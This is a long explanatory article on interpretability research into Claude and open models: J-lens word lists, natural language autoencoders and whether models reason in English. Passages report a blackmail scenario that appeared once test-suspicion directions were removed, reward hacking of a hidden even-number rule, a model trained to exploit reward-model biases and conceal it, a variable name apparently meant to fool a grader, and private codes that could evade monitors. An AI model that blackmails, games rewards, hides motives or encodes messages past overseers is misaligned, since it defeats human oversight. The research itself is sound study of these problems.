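Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, each swap used a random replacement from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps also changed planned rhymes.

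Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions took effect about 17% earlier (in the median case) than swapping the answers, 8 and 6. This suggests that later layers look up the number of legs after the model has identified the animal. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the pattern for 8 and the "ant" direction some of the pattern for 6, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

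In another test, the researchers applied one swap, from "France" to "China", to several questions. Claude then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Anthropic's summary concludes that different computations read from one shared representation of the country. Results were more mixed in the larger experiment behind this example, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words.

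Most of the failed swaps were ones where the original word's direction was already weak. For number words, this could mean that Claude computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or that it represents them in directions that don't match the words for them. Other researchers have found wave patterns for numbers, which makes the second explanation plausible, but the swaps can't show which is correct.

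### The small part of a concept that the model can report

These swaps show that J-lens directions affect answers, but other directions might represent the same concepts and work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues computed concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded Claude's activation before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens directions, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

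In the test, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers replaced its choice with an item that had not been among its ten most likely answers, and counted how often the new item reached the top five.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
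| Rest of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values in every layer, so that the model couldn't write the new concept back into them, the effect of the rest fell to zero.

They had scaled all the edits to the same size, though. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the other part, so scaling both to the same size makes it almost four times stronger, relative to the rest, than in the original vector. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space directions are far more effective for their size, but not that they contribute about 12 times (59/5) as much as the rest when the model runs normally.

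A similar experiment on 90 two-step questions produced a smaller gap. The J-space part of the pattern for the unspoken step accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the researchers again held the J-space directions in place.

### French in the J-space, Spanish on the page

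These swaps don't affect everything Claude does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named its language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, Claude identified the language as French. Its example of a famous author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

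The results were similar for all eight passages. The name of the passage's language, such as "Spanish", appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it made no difference. So even a correct word on the list may be irrelevant to what the model is doing at that moment.

In other cases the list contains almost nothing about a computation. While Claude counted characters to break lines in 11 test passages, the J-lens lists contained practically no numbers, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and in one example the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from F to S. Claude apparently puts the count in the J-space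 when a question requires it, but can break lines without doing so.

To find out what else Claude could do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. They kept directions for words Claude was about to say, because removing those would have directly affected the output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Claude still classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a given text almost as well as before. Its translations, summaries, sonnets and analogies became worse than those of the unedited Haiku 4.5.

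According to Anthropic's summary, recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. The multiple-choice results fit that claim, but the TriviaQA results don't. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that Claude had to answer in its own words, and its score there also fell below Haiku 4.5's. Claude's performance on school maths problems was much less affected when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Written steps seem to replace some of what the model would otherwise keep in the J-space.

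### Why a tenth of the variance is not a tenth of the thinking

With the typical number of directions in each layer, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations beyond what random directions explained. But a small share of the variance can still determine the output, as with the variance that an SAE explains. So even if the J-space is what people can read, this result doesn't show that at least 90% of Claude's thinking is unreadable.

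Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 10 inside quotation marks and −10 outside them, and the second is 1 if the answer to a question is yes and −1 if it is no. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 100 and 1, so the second number accounts for about 1% of the total variance. Yet each number contains one bit of information, and the second alone determines the answer. Later layers can amplify a small number or ignore a large one.

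Claude's weights do favour the J-space in this way. In the middle layers, the MLP step amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but it amplified the output directions of single neurons only about as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also found a small set of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. With these heads switched off, Claude could report a concept the researchers had injected only 9% of the time, down from 54%, but its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

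Other methods can read some of what lies outside the J-space. The researchers compared the J-space with the features of an SAE. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% aligned closely with J-lens directions. The others included features for the first digit of a page range in a citation and for section headers in academic papers. People can easily understand these descriptions, but the J-lens misses the features because Claude would not be about to output the words "first digit of a page range". The 10% is therefore a limit on what the J-lens can read.

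### Things Claude notices but doesn't mention

The J-lens is most useful when a model's words differ from its internal assessment. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the J-lens lists contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

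So Claude's suspicion that it was being tested probably contributed to its good behaviour, though it still refused in 93% of the edited runs. These runs were compared only with unedited ones, so removing an equal number of unrelated directions might also have led to some blackmail.

The researchers also tried to change what Claude represents silently by changing what it would say. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on ethical reflections written in reply. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 is the worst, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same edit had no effect on the model without this training. Claude's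 disposition to say certain words if interrupted had evidently influenced what it did when no one interrupted it. On a second test, the edit reversed less of the improvement.

### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens always returns words from the vocabulary, whatever the activation contains, so readable lists don't prove that the model represents everything in words. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some of the lists. The averaged Jacobian is a linear approximation of many nonlinear layers. It describes the effects of small changes in typical texts, so it may be wrong for a large change or an unusual prompt. The researchers don't know whether the results for early layers are noisy because there is nothing to read there or because the approximation fails over so many layers.

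The lists have no grammar either. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a thought about how many legs a spider has, or to one about eight spiders. If the model also represents how these concepts relate, the J-lens can't show it.

Many concepts have no token of their own. In the blackmail test, the J-lens could show only "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. For one of them, the template lens, Claude writes short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words without using it. The direction for each word is the average activation just before the missing word, corrected for what the activations have in common. This lens found "blackmail", and swapping its directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But it requires a few hundred runs of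 the model per word, and it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

Their oracle lens uses two additional trained models and can produce phrases that nobody listed in advance. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of paracetamol, its phrases included "this dosage be toxic". On Haiku 4.5, the phrases together explained 31% of the variance in activations that the researchers had first rescaled to even out their variation.

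*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which aims to require less preparation. It takes promising first tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them using the original prompt. It then puts each candidate, such as "black hole", into a fixed sentence, records the activations that follow, and checks how well they match the activation under study.

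Gong and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 8 to 70 billion weights, using 2,400 prompts, each with an unspoken concept of several tokens. The right concept was among the top ten in 36.6% of cases when the method started from the J-lens and in 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, which also lists single tokens. With the template lens, the figure was 21.7%. The matching step rarely caused the failures. When they added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens.

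The model has the prompt when it completes the first token, so it can produce a good candidate without any information from the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed 89.9% of the concepts exactly. The evidence that the activation contains the concept therefore has to come from the matching step and from swaps, which moved the models' answers in the predicted direction. Comparing similar prompts also helps. A model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of them contradictory, but the Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for one version and "youngest person" for the other.

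Other researchers can check the single-token results because Anthropic released its code and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia published lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* used one of these lenses for its Gemma example, which reproduces the appearance of "spider" in the list but not the swap that changed the answer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache regard the J-space as a landmark for consciousness research, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

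Gurnee and colleagues also compared word lists with full sentences. An AI investigator judged 18 claims about what Claude had represented in six conversations, using either J-lens lists or the English descriptions from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. It did about equally well with both in four conversations. In a fifth, a user asked for an odd number, but Claude gave an even one after seeing that a hidden rule rewarded even numbers. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 on this conversation with the lists and 10 with the descriptions. The lists included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which it considered too ambiguous to show that Claude suspected a test. The comparison was biased towards the descriptions, because the researchers had used them to establish the right answers.

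## Translating activations into sentences

Sentences, unlike word lists, can show how concepts relate. Language models write sentences easily, so several research groups have had models describe activations in English.

The simplest methods need no training. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts an activation into a prompt, and the model continues the text as if the activation were part of what it had read. Models do this much better after training. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations from conversations that began with a known instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics. They derived the right answers from the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles and found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the text that an activation came from.

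Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, and the question itself hints at the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked about a request to bypass an electronic lock, one oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

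### A round trip through English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor known answers. An NLA turns an activation into an English description and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and works like this:

1. The original model reads a text. A program records its activation **h** at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and scales it to length 1.
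2. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. At a placeholder in this prompt, the program inserts a multiple of **h** where the embedding of a token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description *z* of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one **h** came from, reads *z* but not the original text. A final linear step turns its last activation into a guess, **ĥ**.

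Training minimises the average squared error,

L = E[‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²]

and researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖**h** − **h̄**‖²]

where **h̄** is the average activation. If the error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so an error of 0.15 means that the guess is typically about 22 degrees off. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

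These formulas don't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. Two other parts of the training keep it readable. The first is a warm start, which is needed because an untrained copy of the model has never encountered a middle-layer activation in place of a token and writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about what another model is thinking, which Opus 4.5 made without access to that model's activations.

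After the warm start, training continues with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions.

The second safeguard is a penalty on how far the verbalizer's choice of words drifts from its choices after the warm start. This is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

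D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)), summed over all possible next tokens x,

where q is the token's probability after the warm start and p is its current probability. Suppose the verbalizer used to write a certain word in half-suitable places with a probability of 40% and now does so with 50%. If we lump all other tokens together, D is about 0.02. If it now gives 50% to a meaningless string that used to have a probability of 0.1%, D is about 2.76, well over a hundred times as much. The penalty makes it expensive to develop a private code out of strange tokens, but cheap to replace one ordinary word with another.

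The method is slow. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A trained NLA writes around 500 tokens about each activation, so researchers can't run it on every token of a long transcript.

### Editing the description to change the model

An NLA can also translate in the other direction, which makes interventions easy to set up. Researchers edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor and add the difference to the original activation:

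**Δ** = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. In the couplet about the rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description at the line break. After this edit, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Because the new description contained the word "mouse", the edit may only have made that word more likely, without changing any plan.

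A second experiment avoids this problem. It uses the conversation in which Claude Opus 4.6, after reading a formula that rewards even numbers, answers a request for an odd number with an even one. Opus never mentions the reward, but the NLA's descriptions do. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of a single token at the end of the formula. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a change in a random direction. The edit didn't add the answer to the description, so it must have worked through something that affects the choice between odd and even. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

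NLAs have also helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the answer was in Russian, and the only obvious cue was the word "vodka". But the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer long before Claude used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers untranslated, and they found such examples when they searched the data. The theme of the descriptions was accurate enough to lead them to the faulty data, though this doesn't prove that Claude "believed" the user was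 Russian.

### Unspoken suspicion and a hidden motive

Anthropic has used NLAs to estimate how often Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems used to measure coding ability, the NLA descriptions showed signs of suspicion on 26% of problems. In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, they did so less than 1% of the time. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never voiced suspicion.

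To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of each response, and another model checked the descriptions for references to a test. A response counted if even one description was flagged, so the figures depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of being flagged, 26% of responses would count. The researchers say that the figures are useful for comparing situations, not for measuring how strongly Claude suspects a test.

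They checked the measure in two further ways. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to Claude's activations raised the figure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the figure. They also rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical spectrum into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The figure then stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

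These results show that the measure responds to something that distinguishes tests from real use, but that something may not be suspicion. One description that counted as a sign of suspicion on SWE-bench called the text consistent with the "swebench task format". A model can recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. Šekrst and Geld make the more general objection that a state representing benchmark formatting or an artificial-sounding prompt would respond to the same changes in the same way as suspicion would.

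The other large test was an auditing game, which has a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on made-up documents about an Oxford study, which said that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide it. An AI investigator had to find the reason for the model's odd habits. With an NLA but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

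The investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA helped it connect a habit it had already seen, such as adding chocolate, with the idea of a biased reward model, but didn't help it find many more of the odd habits. When the investigator could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it quickly found the made-up study, and the NLA didn't help further.

The NLA in this game was built from copies of the altered model, so the verbalizer had also been trained on the made-up documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from that training instead of the activation. This makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA can read a hidden motive from a vector, though it hardly matters to an auditor, because the knowledge is in the altered model either way.

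### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found most claims were at least somewhat related to the text, and that general themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse.

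Lek, Xia and colleagues measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). One language model used only the NLA's description to answer questions about the original text and to pick its true continuation from ten candidates. Another split the description into single claims and compared each with the text.

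| Model | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuations | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The same descriptions were therefore very informative and mostly unsupported. In an example from Qwen, the text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the sentence is giving someone's real name, but gets the name wrong, offering "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

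The last column includes claims that the text neither confirms nor contradicts as well as those it contradicts, so it is not a rate of falsehood. An unconfirmed claim could be a correct statement about the model's plans, such as "The next line will end in rabbit," which has no support in the first line of the couplet. The invented names, however, are false, because the text directly contradicts them.

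Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three models. As the FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful but also less well supported and worse written. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects correlated with the FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96. Anthropic's researchers had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude. The two results don't contradict each other, because the groups used different models and definitions. Better reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more truthful in either case.

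This is probably because details hardly affect the reward. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, in descriptions by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto scored reconstructions on a scale where 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. Reconstructions from the original descriptions scored 0.84, and only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The score held up when the descriptions were paraphrased but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depends on the gist of a description.

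The 2% is a lower limit, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, linear probes were also about three times less accurate at finding specific facts than at finding the gist, and Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details aren't in the activation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an activation almost always determines the entire prompt, so this can't be literally true. The details may be there in a form that neither a simple probe nor the NLA can use. A verbalizer whose warm start trained it to write specific, confident summaries then fills the gaps with plausible but invented details.

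In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed the reward to favour accurate claims. Claude Opus 4.8 judged accuracy by comparing the descriptions with the text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement by a university's Korean programme, it wrote of an "academic event" that was "likely" at a university. When they added the reward only for a short final phase, the claims became substantially more accurate and stayed almost as specific.

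Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstructor's task. The usual reward favours descriptions that lead to one good guess, which ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but it doesn't improve the best single guess, because the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points between up and right, the description helps by ruling out up. On three models, this limited the growth of unsupported claims and produced fewer writing defects, while keeping most of the gain in usefulness.

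### Looking for a private code

An NLA could also score well if the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed a code that only they could decode. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Readable text could also contain such a code, for example in its punctuation or paragraph order.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French before the reconstructor read it. Each change would destroy a code that depends on order or exact wording but preserve the text's meaning. Each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summaries of two or three sentences lowered it much more, but they leave out information, so this would be expected even without a code.

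*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Using a separate model to reword the descriptions without changing their meaning damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing each one with a description from a different conversation.

But these tests would miss one type of code. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "the text mentions a lamp" when an activation came from a sad story. The reconstructor could learn that "lamp" means sadness. A French translation would still mention the lamp, so the reconstruction would be as good as before, but a human reader would be wrong about the story.

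Dingeto found codes made of false statements in small artificial models. These models read stories or market scenes with a few blanks, so Dingeto knew exactly what each text contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer filled some blanks with false words that the reconstruction depended on. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of coded blanks that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. A reconstructor that was simply worse would have made less use of the true statements too.

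Nobody has shown that a full-sized NLA uses such a code. The warm start and the KL penalty discourage strange tokens, but they do much less to prevent the verbalizer from producing a wrong name in fluent English. In Anthropic's tests, deleting false claims that were related to the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, so some false claims carry information for the reconstructor. This could be harmless, since the name of the wrong Korean king still points to Korean history, but a code could also develop this way.

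Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study together with small linear predictors, which keep selected facts easy to read from its activations. A separate probe can then check the NLA's claims about those facts. Dingeto tested this on the small open model Pythia-160M, with an adversary that made descriptions false while keeping them good enough to reconstruct the activations well. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 95% of the time, compared with a near-chance 51% without the extra training. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, but an NLA is most useful when nobody knows what to look for.

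A verbalizer can also score well by copying the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, and it copied runs of about 11 tokens on average, compared with about 3 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Much of a high score can therefore come from the recent text alone, without any information about how the model is using that text.

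### Finding a state and explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that accurate reconstruction could not show that a description is a good explanation, even if nobody found any invented details in it. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it without explaining what it does.

They give the example of a state described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain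 how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

There is good evidence that an NLA's descriptions can identify the activations they came from. Denamganaï compared each of 40 descriptions with eight descriptions from other conversations. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstruction from the right description was closer to the activation. The verbalizer also works on vectors that did not come from any text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the old word arithmetic of king − man + woman with activations from four open models and ran the released NLAs on the results. Across about 30,000 combinations, the descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word.

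A verbalizer might have got from "king" to "queen" just by association, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues also looked at cases where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the target. The combined vector still produced the target in 77% to 82% of these cases. This is strong evidence that a verbalizer can name concepts from directions in the activation rather than just guessing a typical text.

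Telling a true description from a nearly identical false one is much harder. Denamganaï had a model change one claim in each description, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and leave almost everything else the same. The reconstruction from the original was closer to the activation in 60.2% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 35 descriptions and a standard error of 6.7 points, this could be chance. The test is also valid only if the original descriptions are true. Lek and colleagues found that over 90% of the NLA's claims for this model lacked support in the text, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. The result still agrees with Dingeto's much larger test, in which changing a detail usually made almost no difference.

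Defenders of NLAs can argue that if the description were irrelevant to what the activation does, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" shouldn't have changed Claude's answer. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but dispute what follows from it. They argue that the edited word selects a different vector, and that Claude may react to this vector as it would to a prompt that says even numbers are penalized.

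In the formula for the intervention, the added vector **Δ** depends only on the two texts, not on the activation that the first text is supposed to describe. Even if the verbalizer had invented the reward, the reconstructor could still turn "penalized" minus "rewarded" into a vector that affects Claude. The experiment therefore shows that the reconstructor can write a meaning into the model. There would be better evidence that the verbalizer read the meaning correctly if the same edit had less effect at tokens where the true description has nothing to do with rewards, or if it had an effect that only the original description predicts.

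The objection has less force when NLAs are used as Anthropic's researchers recommend, with descriptions treated as hypotheses and checked by other means. In the rigged-tool case, for example, the researchers used an attribution graph to confirm Claude's stored answer. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works well for ordinary behaviour but not for the cases that matter most, such as a hidden goal or a suspicion that the model never expresses. In those cases there may be no independent way to find out the truth. During one training task, an NLA for Claude Mythos Preview described a misleading variable name as a trick to fool a grader. One can check that the name was misleading, because it indicated that the program hadn't used a macro when it had, but this check doesn't show whether Claude intended to fool anyone.

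One proposal is for researchers to list claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it. They would then change the wording of each claim about what the state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation and compare the model's behaviour with what the claim predicts.

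Bazzani and Mossing tested one claim about a model's processing whose truth they could check. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the wrong option, they asked the question again without the mark. If Qwen now got it right, the mark had misled it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, the mark hadn't. A judge then used the NLA's description of the activation at the last mark to guess whether the mark had misled Qwen. The judge's performance improved over the NLA's first 100 training steps but not afterwards, and none of the improvements to the NLA helped.

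An activation may not contain information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, because that run never happened. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

NLAs did better at revealing information that was present in Qwen's activations but hard to elicit by questioning it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to work out a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. This advantage may disappear in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

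Scores on one of these tasks, identifying the historical period, rose early in training and then fell, even though the reconstruction kept getting better. The same happened with maths problems that Qwen had to answer immediately, where the judge looked for a plausible method in the description, such as the use of a particular formula. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer has limited space, and that training replaces information about the method with information that is more useful for reconstructing the vector.

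## Whether the internal code is shared across human languages and across models

Nearly all the word lists and descriptions that researchers get from activations are in English. This could be because the researchers' tools produce English, or because the models work in English whatever language the user writes in. If the second explanation were right, the numbers would be an encoding of a language that people can read.

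### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, a family of open models whose training text was 89.7% English, works internally in English even when the prompt is in other languages. They gave the models four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" (flower). Other prompts asked the models to repeat a word or fill in a word missing from a sentence. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could use the logit lens to compare the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at every layer.

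In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese one had a noticeable probability in the first 40. From layer 41 to 70, English was more probable, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. Chinese became more probable only in the last ten layers. Results for German, French and Russian were similar, but the English phase was less pronounced when the model only had to repeat a word.

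This could mean that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then into Chinese, or that it uses a concept that belongs to no language but is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one.

The logit lens can't distinguish between these readings, because it returns tokens even for an activation that belongs to no language. In an invented example, an activation has two numbers. The first represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents the language, with positive values for English and negative values for Chinese. The unembedding vector is (3, 1) for "flower" and (2, −2) for 花. The activation (2, 0) represents a flower in no particular language, but "flower" scores 6 and 花 scores 4, so the lens gives "flower" a probability of 88%. If a later layer adds (0, −2), the scores become 4 and 8, and the model will almost certainly write 花.

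Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading. In the layers where English words dominated, most of the activation pointed in directions that hardly affect the score of any token, so it could also carry a lot of information other than an English word. They conclude that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English because the model was trained on so much English text.

### Putting a book in place of a lemon

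If a model represents concepts separately from languages, it should be possible to change one without the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this on the smallest Llama 2 model in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the same place in the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

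| Layer at which they copied the activation | Most likely answer to the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At this position, the model evidently determines the output language a few layers before it brings in the concept. When Dumas and colleagues instead replaced the activations at the word "lemon", the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", changing the concept but not the language.

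They then averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts with five different input languages. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part **c** and a part **l** for the language:

average = **c** + (**l**₁ + **l**₂ + **l**₃ + **l**₄ + **l**₅) / 5

Averaging the vectors across languages keeps the part they share. The model translated this average better than a vector from a single prompt. If it had a separate representation of books for each language, the average should have been a mixture it couldn't translate. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages didn't bring this improvement, so the gain didn't come just from smoothing out noise. Five other models also translated the averages better.

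This is good evidence against a separate code for each language, at least for simple things such as books and lemons. Dumas and colleagues didn't test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which have no close equivalent in most languages. Their result also doesn't rule out English as the shared code. If the model turned all five words into the English "book", their average would still mean "book".

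### The case for English

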